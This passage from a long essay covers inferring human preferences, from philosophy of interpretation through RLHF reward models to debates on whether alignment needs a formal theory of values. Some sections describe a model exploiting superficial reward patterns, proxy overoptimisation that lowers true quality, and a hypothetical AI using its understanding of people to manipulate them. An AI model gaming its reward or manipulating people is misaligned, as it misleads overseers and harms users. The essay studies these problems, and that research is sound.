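However, they seem to favour the explanation that she plans flawlessly, which hardly anyone believes. Truthfulness helps, because Ana says she is trying to cut down. Lewis also lets desires change over time, so she might really want the doughnut more while it is in front of her. He admits that sometimes no interpretation fits every principle perfectly and that different compromises are possible. His example is "the confused desires of a compulsive thief". Ana may be a milder case, in which case there is no exact fact about how much she wants to avoid doughnuts.

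Lewis's principles are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Armstrong holds that observers share such assumptions because human minds are built alike, whereas Lewis holds that somebody who rejected them wholesale would no longer be talking about desire. If a visitor insisted that Ana wants to ruin her health, even though everything she says, does and feels suggests the opposite, we would suspect that the visitor didn't know what "wants" means.

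Lewis does not believe that two very different interpretations could both fit all the principles perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the principles. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns an observer who has no such principles, so it doesn't refute this view, but it does show how much the principles must rule out.

Other philosophers doubt that interpretation requires charity at all. McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, argues that if Davidson were right about charity, traditional sceptical worries, such as whether there is an external world, would not arise. Since they obviously do, he concludes that charity isn't necessary for attributing beliefs. Similarly, if charity is part of what "desire" means, it is hard to see how we could ever discover a creature whose basic values were completely unlike ours.

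Davidson and Lewis also disagreed about whether anyone could write the whole theory down. Lewis thought we could probably state all the mental facts about Karl in the language of physics, taken broadly. In "Mental Events" (1970), Davidson argued that no strict laws connect mental descriptions with physical ones, because we attribute beliefs and desires by a standard of rationality that has no counterpart in physics.

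McDowell's argument gives some support to Davidson. Under the principle of charity, an interpreter uses her own view of what Karl ought to want. If no code can capture that view, no code can fully capture the principle. Lewis could state his six principles in only a few pages because he left the interpreter to decide what counts as a good reason.

### Are preferences facts in the head?

De Font-Reaulx takes a person's values to be psychological facts. He cites neuroscience research to support the claim that brains calculate expected value in a common currency. Armstrong similarly looks for partial preferences in people's mental models, although he also thinks that calling something a preference is an interpretation. If preferences are psychological facts, then "Ana wants fewer doughnuts" is true when it matches what is in her mind, however strange her desires are. This view easily explains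 how all her colleagues could be wrong about her.

But scientists would still need a way to recognise a preference, and they would rely on the same platitudes as Lewis. Suppose they discover a signal in Ana's brain that gets stronger when she sees a doughnut. They might call it a signal of wanting because similar signals in other people occur when they choose, work for and enjoy things. If they then found that it was strongest for everything she avoids, complains about and is relieved to escape, they would conclude that they had misnamed it.

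The two views are therefore compatible in ordinary cases. The platitudes describe what a desire does, and a brain scan might reveal which part of Ana's brain does it. Looking at other people may also help. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis admitted that he had stated the problem too individualistically, and that his question would be the right one only if Karl were a unique being. A circuit in Ana's brain might count as a desire for health because of what such circuits do in most people, even if it usually doesn't stop her from eating a doughnut in front of her.

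The views lead to different conclusions when no single part of the brain does everything we expect of a desire. If one circuit controls Ana's hand when a colleague offers her the box, and another controls what she says to her flatmate, someone has to decide whether her plans matter more than her impulses, or accept that the question has no exact answer.

The fact that people can learn the skill supports only the conclusion that some finite process in Priya's and Tom's heads is enough to work out what others want in familiar cases, and that somebody could in principle describe it. It doesn't follow that the description would be short, make sense to a reader, or give correct answers about people and situations very unlike those Priya and Tom grew up with. A compact theory may still exist even though nobody has found one yet, just as English speakers formed plurals correctly for centuries before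 anyone wrote down the rule.

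## Can machines learn to infer preferences without being given a theory?

Nobody gave Priya or Tom a written procedure for working out what Ana wants, and engineers rarely write one for machines either. They usually collect examples of human judgement and train a neural network to reproduce them. The only theory in the most common method is a formula for how people choose between two things. The formula doesn't include doughnuts, health or temptation, but it relies on assumptions about people, some of which are false.

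### One score for each answer

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots to do things that people can recognise but can't easily define or demonstrate, such as a backflip. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and said which they preferred. One network learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a score, while another learned to move the robot in ways that would score highly. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach the backflip.

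Companies then applied the method to language models. Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. People compare answers to the same question, a network called a reward model learns to score them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

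If r(A) is the score of answer A, the reward model predicts people's choices with the formula

P(A over B) = e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B)))

This is the noisy choice rule from inverse planning, applied to two options. Statisticians call it the Bradley–Terry model. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one will win.

To train the network, engineers need a measure of how badly it predicted each choice. They use

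loss = −log P(chosen answer over rejected answer)

Suppose Ana asks a chatbot how to avoid the doughnuts at work. Answer A is to bring her own snack, and answer B is to have more willpower. If the reward model gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0, it predicts that a person comparing them will choose A with probability 0.73. The loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, if the person chooses A, and 1.31 if they choose B. If A's score were 4, the two losses would be 0.02 and 4.02, so the loss is much larger when the model is confident and wrong. Training changes the network a little at a time to reduce the average loss over all the comparisons.

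The formula doesn't specify what makes an answer good, so the network has to learn this from the examples. It starts with some knowledge, because engineers usually build a reward model by taking a language model already trained on a great deal of text and adding a final layer that outputs one number. The reward model can therefore use whatever the language model has learned about snacks, willpower and tactful advice. If anything in the system plays the role of Lewis's common-sense principles about desire, it is somewhere in the network and was learned rather than written by hand.

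### The assumptions that remain

The formula does include one normative assumption, that people choose what they prefer more often than not. This is enough to rule out the interpretation that Ana wants to ruin her health but plans against her own preferences.

Christiano and colleagues made further assumptions about mistakes. People sometimes choose the wrong clip even when the right answer is obvious, so they assumed that 10% of answers were random. The predicted probability then becomes

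0.9 × (probability from the formula) + 0.05

No choice can have a probability below 5%, so the loss from a single contrary answer is at most about 3. Without this limit, one careless click could have a large effect on the scores. The formula also assumes people don't care when something good happens within a clip, so it can't represent impatience.

People could also say that two clips were equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or that they couldn't compare them. Christiano and colleagues left the pairs that people couldn't compare out of the data. The data would therefore omit the answer of the person who can't rank a career in law against one in music, but the network would still give both careers a score.

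### When one score isn't enough

In *Lecture 2* of his course on these methods, Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes two common ways it fails. One is that people's preferences may form a cycle. Suppose people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 80% of the time. The network's best fit gives all three the same score and predicts that people will choose each option in a pair half the time, which misses all three strong preferences.

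Scores can fail to fit people's choices even when there is no cycle. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each pair of scores must differ by 1. A's score is then 2 higher than C's, so people should choose A over C 88% of the time. If they do so only 73% of the time, their majority choices are transitive, but no set of scores fits all three percentages exactly. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the general condition for an exact fit, which is that the score differences implied by people's choices must add up to zero around any loop of comparisons. This condition usually fails if people pay attention to different things in different comparisons.

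The other problem is that people disagree. The RLHF Book gives two replies to someone who is panicking about a presentation. One tells him to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other says that this sounds stressful and suggests one quick run-through. If half of raters strongly prefer the blunt reply and half strongly prefer the warm one, the two replies get equal scores, just as they would if nobody cared about tone. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that comparisons of two answers can't in general distinguish disagreement from indifference, and that researchers need people to rank at least three answers.

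A good fit doesn't guarantee that the scores represent preferences either. People may favour a familiar format out of habit. Suppose a correct answer is better by 1 on the things people attend to, but a wrong answer gains 1.5 from its format. People will choose the wrong answer more often, and a reward model can fit those choices perfectly by scoring the wrong answer 0.5 higher. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* proves that without further restrictions, observers can't separate what people value from what they notice and what they choose by default. This is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, though here the observer has already assumed a rule for how people choose.

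The gap between two scores also depends on how often people choose one answer over the other, which isn't the same as how much they care. If everybody slightly prefers an answer without a spelling mistake, the gap will be large. Meta tried to correct for this in Llama 2 by asking people how much better the chosen answer was and requiring a wider gap when they said it was much better. According to Lambert, Meta dropped the correction in Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk.

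Reinforcement learning then raises the average score, which treats the scores as utilities for gambles. A model whose answers score 4 half the time and 0 otherwise counts as equal to one whose answers always score 2. The people comparing answers never said how they felt about such gambles. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that RLHF relies on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to justify a single score, although "essentially none" of its conditions hold for this kind of data. That is a little too strong, since experiments suggest that people's choices between simple options are mostly transitive. But he is right that people's answers shift with time and framing, and that one number has to combine honesty, tone, length and much else.

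### Written criteria

In 2026, companies train language models only partly by comparing pairs of answers. The RLHF Book describes these comparisons as one of three kinds of training, alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Several developers now also use rubrics, or written lists of criteria, for tasks without a definite right answer. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training on checkable or rubric-graded tasks as a standard stage.

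The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it went further and replaced conventional reward models, which output only a score, with a "generative" reward model. This is a language model that reasons about an answer before grading it. The same network writes and grades answers, and DeepSeek trains it to do both. The company says this gives very robust grades and needs only a small set of human judgements.

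*GLM-5* (2026), a report on another Chinese model, describes using fixed rules where possible, together with two kinds of reward model. One kind gives steady scores but is easy to exploit with superficial patterns, while the other, generative reward models, is harder to exploit but less consistent. The developers also include answers by human experts, because a model that learns only from model-written answers tends to become wordy and formulaic.

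Rubrics bring back some explicit theory. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists the criteria for chat and role-play in GLM-5, which include creativity, coherence and consistency over a long conversation. A person can read these criteria and object to them, which is hard to do with a billion numbers in a network. But somebody or something still has to decide what counts as coherent, just as Lewis's interpreter had to decide what counts as a good reason. The survey notes that companies have only partly documented how they use such criteria, so outsiders can't easily tell how much the criteria affect a model's behavior.

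Another weakness of DeepSeek's method is that the network grades its own answers. If it has learned people's preferences incorrectly, it may give its own mistakes high grades, and researchers would have to use the small set of human judgements to find them.

### Learning people's mistakes

Reward models learn what people prefer but rely on a fixed formula for how they choose. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn how people choose as well. They imagine a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A program that attributed this to impatience might conclude that she enjoys writing late into the night, and might then delete her paper so that she could write it again.

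Shah and colleagues used simulated people so that they would know the true rewards. Each simulated walker moved around a 14-by-14 grid on which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some walkers planned perfectly. Others gave in to nearby rewards, took long detours to avoid them, saw only a few steps ahead, or misjudged the chance that a step would go wrong. Each type also had a version that chose partly at random, which made 12 kinds of walker. The planner was a neural network that took a map and a set of rewards and produced a policy.

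Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that this can't work without assumptions about the planner. Shah and colleagues assumed that a walker plans the same way on every map, and tried two additional assumptions separately. In one version, they gave the program the true rewards on 7,000 maps. It learned the planner from those and used that planner to infer the rewards on 1,000 others. In the other, they gave the program none of the true rewards, but started its planner as an imitation of a perfect one, on the assumption that people are close to rational. Training then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

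Shah and colleagues evaluated each method by giving the inferred rewards to a perfect planner and measuring how much of the true reward the planner collected.

| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume walkers plan perfectly | 67.0% |
| Assume walkers plan perfectly apart from random slips | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from maps with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from near-perfect planning | 86.4% |
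| Learn planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% |

Learning the planner worked better than making either of the standard assumptions. In an interview with Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, Shah said he had expected the known rewards to help much more than they did.

The program in the last row recovered almost none of the reward, but it was the best at predicting what the walkers would do when the rewards stayed the same and the walls moved. It predicted 72.4% of the perfect walkers' moves, and no other method predicted more than 63.6%. It also came first for the other 11 kinds of walker. A researcher who judged the methods only by their predictions would therefore have chosen the one that had learned almost nothing about what the walkers wanted.

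The network also planned inaccurately. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planning formula, they recovered 98.1% of the reward from perfect walkers, compared with 86.9% for the network that had seen some rewards. They conclude that the loss from inaccurate planning is much larger than the benefit of learning biases, but their full results are more mixed. The exact formula also did better with walkers who gave in to temptation but never slipped. For walkers who planned well but slipped at random, it recovered only 8.7% of the reward, compared with 91.4% for the network.

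These assumptions would be harder to satisfy with real people. Shah and colleagues admit that people probably have different biases in different tasks, as Ana seems to. Filan also points out that many human errors come from false beliefs about the situation, which the experiment mostly left out.

Someone would also have to know what a real person wants in at least some cases. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, because two tickets give twice the chance of winning and should therefore be worth exactly twice as much. This works only for people who maximise expected utility, which many people who face the Allais choices don't do.

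### Predicting choices without explaining them

If learning preferences requires assumptions, a machine might predict choices without inferring preferences at all. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Joshua Peterson and colleagues tested how much theory is needed to predict choices. They collected people's choices between about 10,000 pairs of gambles and trained networks that ranged from strict versions of expected utility to models with almost no constraints. The networks that followed a theory predicted better when trained on little data, but the least constrained ones predicted better when trained on a lot. A model that mixed a few simple theories came close to the best and was still understandable to a person.

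Theory can help even when there is plenty of data. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, Ori Plonsky and colleagues (2025) gave a machine-learning program the predictions and components of a psychological model of risky choice as inputs. The combination predicted choices more accurately than networks trained on large datasets without these inputs, and it generalized better to new experimental settings. The psychological model was not especially accurate by itself, so a theory can apparently be useful here even if it isn't quite right.

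Centaur is a much broader attempt. Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained an existing language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models did in almost every experiment. It also did well when the researchers changed the story around a task, for example by replacing spaceships with magic carpets.

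Critics doubt that Centaur has learned how people think. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in some tasks with misleading ones and found that Centaur could still predict the original participants' choices fairly well. This suggests it was relying partly on patterns in the sequence of choices rather than on the instructions. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues had Centaur make every choice in a task itself and found that its behaviour departed from people's. Predicting a participant's next choice is easier because the model is given all the participant's earlier choices.

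Even a perfect version of Centaur would predict what people choose without determining what they want. It would predict that someone facing the Allais problem will choose lottery 2 and then lottery 3, but that prediction would not show whether either choice is a mistake.

### What people leave unsaid

Language models may be better able to judge what Ana wants, because they learn from text in which people discuss motives as well as act on them. James Strachan and colleagues compared several models with 1,907 people in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024). In one test, a character hints at something and the reader has to work out what she wants. OpenAI's GPT-4 did at least as well as people on hints and false beliefs, but worse at recognising unintentionally tactless remarks. Further tests suggested that it often identified the likely explanation but did not commit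 to it.

A model may score well on a well-known test because it has seen similar tests before. In 2023 Tomer Ullman made small changes to a classic problem about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In the usual version, a woman who can't see inside the bag believes the label. Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed it contained chocolate. Newer models are far more capable, so this failure reveals little about them, but altering the wording is still a good way to check whether a model's answer depends on the situation described or on a familiar story.

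*SimpleToM* (2024), by Yuling Gu and colleagues, uses everyday situations instead. In one, Mary picks up a tube of crisps, not knowing that they have gone mouldy, and walks to the till. Models that correctly said Mary didn't know about the mould often failed to predict that she would pay for the crisps. They did even worse when asked whether paying was reasonable. A model may therefore correctly say what someone knows but fail to use that when predicting or judging what the person does.

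Tests from 2025 come closer to what an assistant has to do. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, Siyan Zhao and colleagues had users mention a preference early in a conversation and later make a relevant request without repeating it. After ten turns, most of the models respected the preference less than 10% of the time unless they got help, such as a reminder. In *UserBench*, Cheng Qian and colleagues tested models with simulated users who were planning trips and revealed their preferences gradually and indirectly. Even the best models uncovered fewer than 30% of those preferences by asking.

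Neither of these 2025 tests shows how well a human assistant would do, and both used models that developers have since replaced. Training can also reduce such failures. According to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, the original model often answered the latest message but dropped a requirement from an earlier one. After training on single requests with complicated constraints, its score on a test of longer conversations rose by 8.3 points, without anyone having to give it a theory of why earlier requests still matter. But these requirements had been stated, and it is harder to check whether a model has understood a wish that nobody expressed.

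### Predicting what a patient would choose

When a patient is unconscious, others may only be able to infer which treatments the patient would want. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would use surveys of what people of a given age, sex and background tend to want to estimate what a particular patient would choose. Relatives predict such choices correctly about 68% of the time, and early work suggested that rules of this kind could be about as accurate.

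Brian Earp and colleagues (2024) suggested a more personal version in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. Developers would adapt a language model to one patient by training it on material such as her emails, earlier medical decisions and answers to questions. This could address the main complaint about the survey method, that it treats her as a typical member of a group. She may have good reasons to refuse resuscitation even if nearly all her neighbours want it.

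The personal version was a proposal, and any test of it would have to rely on answers about imaginary illnesses, as tests of relatives' predictions do. If a patient refused treatment in the past because she was depressed, a program that learned from her decisions might also predict that she would refuse again. Even if the prediction were accurate, her doctors would want to know whether the refusal reflected her values, which they couldn't learn from the prediction alone.

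### Does understanding values make alignment easier?

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that language models had already weakened an old worry among writers on AI safety, that it would be hard to specify what people value. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the example of an "Outcome Pump", a machine that grants wishes literally. If you ask it to get your mother out of a burning building, it may blow up the building, which gets her out but kills her. It seemed that you would need to list everything you cared about, and would be bound to forget something.

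But Barnett pointed out that if you describe this rescue to GPT-4, it will answer that the rescue is a bad one because it kills your mother. It gives sensible answers about many other cases too. So engineers have something like a usable function from outcomes to human judgements of them, even though nobody wrote it down. Barnett claimed that specifying human values, at about the level of an ordinary person's judgement, had turned out to be easier than some people had expected. He didn't claim that this solves alignment.

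Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected a very intelligent AI to understand what people want, since that would help it predict and influence them, but they doubted that anyone could make it pursue those things. A confidence trickster, for example, understands that his victim wants a safe investment and uses that understanding to rob her, so he becomes more dangerous as he understands her better.

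Barnett anticipated this reply by distinguishing an AI that privately understands human values from a judge that engineers can consult and use as a training target. He argued that engineers now have such a judge. DeepSeek's later generative reward model roughly fits that description, which gives his argument some support. Even so, a good judge doesn't ensure that the trained system cares about what the judge is meant to measure. *GLM-5* warns that a model may learn to exploit superficial patterns in a reward instead of improving. The judge may also be wrong in unusual cases, and hard optimisation tends to find them.

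The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what earlier writers meant and how much of the problem remains, and less about what language models understand. Barnett is right that engineers can start without a complete list of human values, but his critics are also right that a correct answer to a question about the burning building doesn't show what a system will do when it has to carry out the rescue.

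### Is caring a small extra step?

In *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (2023), Kaj Sotala argues that understanding people may supply most of what caring about them requires. He suggests that people simulate each other all the time, even when they don't care about each other. Two people can carry a table across a room without discussing who takes which end, because each can imagine what the other expects. Kindness, in his view, uses the same simulation and adds one component that makes a person value the outcomes the simulated person would want.

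Sotala's example is a friend who collects dolls. He has no interest in dolls, but imagining her pleasure at a new one makes him happy. If she lost interest in them, he would want to know so that he could please her in another way. An AI that follows instructions well must already simulate people to some extent. Sotala concludes that engineers may need to add only the last component, so making AI more capable could provide much of what alignment needs.

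Sotala discusses several objections. One is that human kindness may be a complicated product of our evolutionary history. He accepts that evolution produced complicated rules about when people feel kind, jealous or afraid, but he thinks the underlying drive is simple. Another objection is that people may use the same brain machinery to represent themselves and others, so that imagining someone else's pain is itself painful. Language models work very differently. Sotala replies that they still seem to simulate people fairly well, and that some autistic people learn to understand others through explicit models instead of intuition.

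This reply shows that a different kind of mind could learn to simulate people, but it doesn't explain why the simulation should matter to that mind, which was also part of the objection. One commenter warned that kindness may feel simple only because the complex brain circuits that produce it work unconsciously. Another proposed a test. If caring about others is simple, somebody should be able to write a short program that captures everything relevant about it.

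In another of Sotala's examples, a servant and a despot carry a table, and the servant takes the longer route. Even if he hates the despot, he has to simulate the despot's wishes accurately because he will suffer if he gets them wrong. Since the simulation works without kindness, the extra component must account for the whole difference between a loyal friend and a frightened servant. Sotala doesn't say in detail how that component works or how engineers could tell whether an AI had it.

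He also notes that an AI might care about one person or a small group and ignore everybody else. Even if an AI had to consider only Ana, and could accurately simulate her both in front of the box and talking to her flatmate, it would still need an assumption about which simulation reflects her preferences.

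## Does AI alignment need a formal theory of preferences?

Designers might give an AI the assumptions it needs about Ana in a formal theory, or the AI might learn them from examples, as people do. In 2019 the AI safety researchers Gordon Seidoh Worley and Rohin Shah argued about this in an online discussion of Armstrong's research agenda. Armstrong had listed four possible ways to get an aligned AI, and his agenda pursued the one that starts from a "grounded definition of human preferences".

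### What Worley and Shah disagreed about

Worley complained that few people working on AI saw the need for such a definition. Shah gave the main argument for doing without one, which is that a superintelligent AI will be able to work out what people prefer, so its designers only have to give it an incentive to do so and to act on what it finds. He also rejected the idea that such an AI must behave as if it maximised a utility function. If it had to, its designers would first need to find the right function.

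Worley called this passing the buck, because somebody would still have to keep the AI aligned while it worked out people's preferences, and then judge its answer. For that, he wanted a theory that would hold even when a machine applied it to extreme cases. He compared our understanding of values with the state of mathematics 120 years earlier, when mathematicians still assumed that any condition defines a set. Bertrand Russell showed that this assumption leads to a contradiction, since the set of all sets that don't contain themselves would contain itself if and only if it didn't.

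The comparison partly supports both sides. Mathematicians had proved correct theorems for centuries without secure foundations, and the contradiction appeared only when someone took the idea of a set to an extreme, but extreme cases were exactly what Worley was worried about.

Shah replied that Worley was describing a theory of preferences, which is less than a grounded definition. A theory is a general account of what preferences are. A grounded definition also requires someone to run a computation that produces a representation of what people actually prefer. In Ana's case, the theory might rank her considered judgements above her impulses, while the definition would yield the number she assigns to declining a doughnut. Shah mainly argued that nobody needs the number before building the AI, and he was unsure whether they need the theory. It would help people judge whether an AI was aligned,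 but he could also imagine feeling confident without it if he had a good theory of how agents optimise and a reliable way to make one try to help people.

Worley thought this plan contained a hidden theory of what people want. Shah answered that the hidden details were in the words "optimization", "try" and "help", and that helping someone may not require a prior account of what she wants. A new flatmate can start helping Ana without such an account by asking her what she wants. But if she tells him on Monday to hide the doughnuts and asks him on Friday where they are, he will need at least a rough idea of what she wants.

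Armstrong said that his theorem made even Shah's plan difficult. Shah distinguished designing an explicit system for learning preferences, which he agreed was hard, from letting a generally capable system learn them. Armstrong said that even a superintelligent AI wouldn't know what people want, because "what humans want" is undefined until somebody adds an assumption. It could know what people say they want, or what they would agree they want after reflection. Engineers could choose one of these substitutes. That choice is a normative assumption, but it can be stated in one sentence and is far from a formal theory.

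By the end, Worley was arguing that an unnecessary theory would be better than lacking one that alignment turned out to need, and that hardly anyone was working on one. Shah agreed with almost all of this, though he was more pessimistic about the chances of success. They still disagreed about whether alignment needs a theory, and Worley suspected this came from deeper beliefs they hadn't managed to make explicit.

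### A friend with superpowers

They tried again the next year in the comments on Worley's *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* (2020). Shah said that he and his friends were all confused about human values, yet his friends were more or less aligned with him. An AI that was like his friends but superintelligent sounded broadly fine to him. Worley replied that friends seem aligned only because they can't optimise very hard. He appealed to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises for it.

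Shah asked whether it would be good or bad for the world if a friend became ten times more intelligent. Worley expected it to be bad. He thought that most people bumble, so their good and bad actions tend to cancel out, but that a much more capable person who was slightly wrong about how to do good could do serious harm. His examples were Stalin's collectivisation of farms, Tokugawa Iemitsu's closing of Japan and Hugo Chávez's nationalisation of industries, all carried out by rulers who he thought had meant well.

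These examples are weak for two reasons. It is doubtful that Stalin meant well, and a better theory of values might not have prevented the harm. When Shah asked why nobody had undone the policies, Worley said that the rulers and their successors still believed that the good outweighed the harm, or that the harm was hard to see at the time. If so, much of the damage came from power that nobody could correct.

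Shah accepted that a well-intentioned superintelligent AI could make mistakes, but he thought catastrophic ones unlikely. He also objected that Worley had given no argument for his claim that hard optimisation would ruin an imperfect measure of values. Worley replied that he had argued for it elsewhere. Researchers have since measured the effect, so this part of the dispute no longer depends on intuition.

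### Is this just another thing machines can't do yet?

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019), Gleave, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, was unimpressed by the warning that nobody knew how to model human preferences properly. He answered that we also didn't know how to do "lots of things humans can do", and that a missing ability is worrying only if machines lack it while they have most of the others. He guessed that learning from large amounts of unlabelled data might give machines human concepts and a good start on learning values.

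In 2026 the remark is no longer reassuring, because machines have gained many of the abilities they lacked. Gleave mentioned learning from a few examples and applying old knowledge to new tasks, and language models now routinely do both. His guess has held up well, however, since language models learned to judge cases like the burning building mostly from text, without a formal model of preferences. Machines may therefore judge such cases for years without anyone having a formal theory of preferences, as people always have.

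Gleave gave more weight to the argument that machines can solve problems that people can't, but only when people can specify the problem. On this view, the danger is the gap between how well machines optimise and how well people can specify what to optimise. General progress in AI doesn't necessarily close this gap, because it also improves optimisation.

He thought there was about a 10% chance that every AI not designed from mathematical principles would be unsafe. In that case, a formal theory of preferences might be necessary, but he doubted that anyone could build a formally verified AI in time.

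### Unfamiliar situations

Armstrong expects people's shared assumptions to fail if a powerful AI transforms the world in strange ways. Suppose a company offers Ana a pill that removes her taste for doughnuts. Most of her friends would call this help, but they would probably call it sabotage if the pill removed her wish to eat fewer. If the pill instead made her content with whatever she does, her friends might disagree about whether that gives her what she wants, and some would not know.

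This shows that tacit judgement fails in some cases, but not that a formal theory would be right in them. Physicists trust their equations far from the original evidence partly because they can check them against new observations. A theory of preferences that fits all our familiar judgements would give some answer about the contentment pill, but we could check that answer only against our own judgement, which has already failed in this case. A written theory would still help, because people could see which assumption produced the answer and argue about it before an AI acted on it.

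Armstrong doesn't expect to derive the necessary assumptions from first principles either. *Figuring out what Alice wants* calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because researchers can extract the assumptions that people already make. A commenter objected that these assumptions are as hard to identify as preferences. If we can't work out what Ana wants from her behaviour, we also can't work out how Priya reached her judgements about Ana from the judgements themselves. Armstrong conceded that identifying the assumptions is no easier than identifying preferences, but he thought both were possible by examining people's mental models rather than only their behaviour.

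The commenter then raised a problem that would remain even if this worked. An AI might search through many more possible actions than a person considers, so it would keep finding odd cases where the person's mental model gives bad answers. Armstrong replied with the example of someone who thinks she should help a drowning person if it's easy to do so. "Drowning" and "help" have clear central examples and fuzzy edges. He would have the AI treat her preference as strong in the central cases and much weaker towards the edges, where her preferences about her own preferences would start to matter more.

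This use of formalism is more promising than extending a theory to every possible case, because the representation would include some record of where it stops being reliable. Someone would still have to judge how far a given case is from the centre. The contentment pill, for example, resembles an antidepressant in some ways and brainwashing in others.

The argument is also stronger if unfamiliar situations arrive quickly. People have extended their ideas of consent to organ donation, and of property to software, through decades of argument and without a formal theory. They would have less chance to do so if an AI brought about as much change in a few months.

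### Doing better than people

Paul Christiano, whose team taught the simulated robot its backflip, gives another reason for a theory in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. A machine that used this table to copy her perfectly would perform only as well as she does. To do better, it would need a model of which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, and Christiano argues that this model "isn't an afterthought".

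Sometimes a crude model of mistakes is enough. Suppose a driver passes ten junctions and takes the better road at each one 88% of the time. A machine that copied her, mistakes included, would get all ten right on 0.88¹⁰, or about 28%, of journeys. A machine that treated her mistakes as random, and took the road she chooses most often at each junction, would get all ten right every time. But if she avoids a bridge every day because she wrongly believes it's closed, the second machine will avoid it too, and may infer that she dislikes bridges.

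Christiano accepts that simple models of this kind work in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another. He doubts they would work for designing a city, running a company or setting policy, where people make many mistakes that aren't random. He also thinks a full model of human mistakes would be about as hard to write down as one of human behaviour. Ordinary machine learning won't find one, because it is trained to make accurate predictions, and accurate predictions don't show which behaviour is mistaken. For example, the model that best predicted the simulated walkers' behaviour learned almost nothing about what they wanted.

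The people who compared the backflip clips probably couldn't do a backflip themselves, and the robot learned one without any model of why people find it difficult. If people can recognise good results that they couldn't produce, a machine can outperform them by learning from their judgements. This defeats the claim that machines need a model of people's mistakes in acting. But people also make mistakes in judging. Residents may approve a plan for their street because the drawing has trees in it, and find out ten years later that the traffic is bad.

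We could try to reduce mistaken verdicts instead of modelling them. Sophie Bridgers, answering a reader who doubted the reliability of introspection and preference judgements, suggests using experts from different cultures, deliberation, incentives to think carefully, and AI assistance to counter human biases. The residents could ask for a traffic forecast and argue about it with their neighbours before they vote.

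*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a version called "amplified oversight", for AI systems that know more than the people overseeing them. The system helps explain the reasons for its output, so that a person can judge the output almost as if she knew what the system knew. The underlying standard is that people should know everything the AI "knew" when it produced an output, and should always correctly endorse that output.

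Using the word "correctly" requires a normative assumption about what makes one endorsement better than another. More information and more time plausibly make an endorsement better, and people can agree on that without listing every human bias. So Christiano's argument shows that we need some view of what improves a judgement, but it doesn't show that we need a complete theory of error, unless better-informed people still make the same mistakes.

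### Optimising an imperfect score

The third argument for a theory is Worley's, that hard optimisation turns small errors in a measure into large ones. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton tested something like this in a 2023 paper. They couldn't ask people to judge every answer, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model to stand in for people's true preferences. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a language model to score well on the proxy and tracked its score on the gold model.

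They measured the amount of optimisation by K, a statistic that is zero when the language model gives the same answers as before and grows as its answers move away from them. At first the gold score rose in proportion to √K. Beyond a certain point, it fell. In an invented example with the same shape, the gold score is 2√K − K/2:

| Amount of optimisation (K) | Gold score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 |
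| 9 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 0 |

An engineer who looked only at the proxy could push K well past 4 without noticing that the answers were getting worse.

The models in that experiment are old, but the pattern isn't confined to them. As Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, point out, a 2024 study found the same rise and fall in methods that train on comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. They also asked how the result depends on the number of comparisons, which earlier work had left unclear. They proved that, in a simplified model, the improvement in the true score can't exceed

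σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question, and σ is the spread of the true scores. The "min" means that the scarcer of optimisation and data sets the limit.

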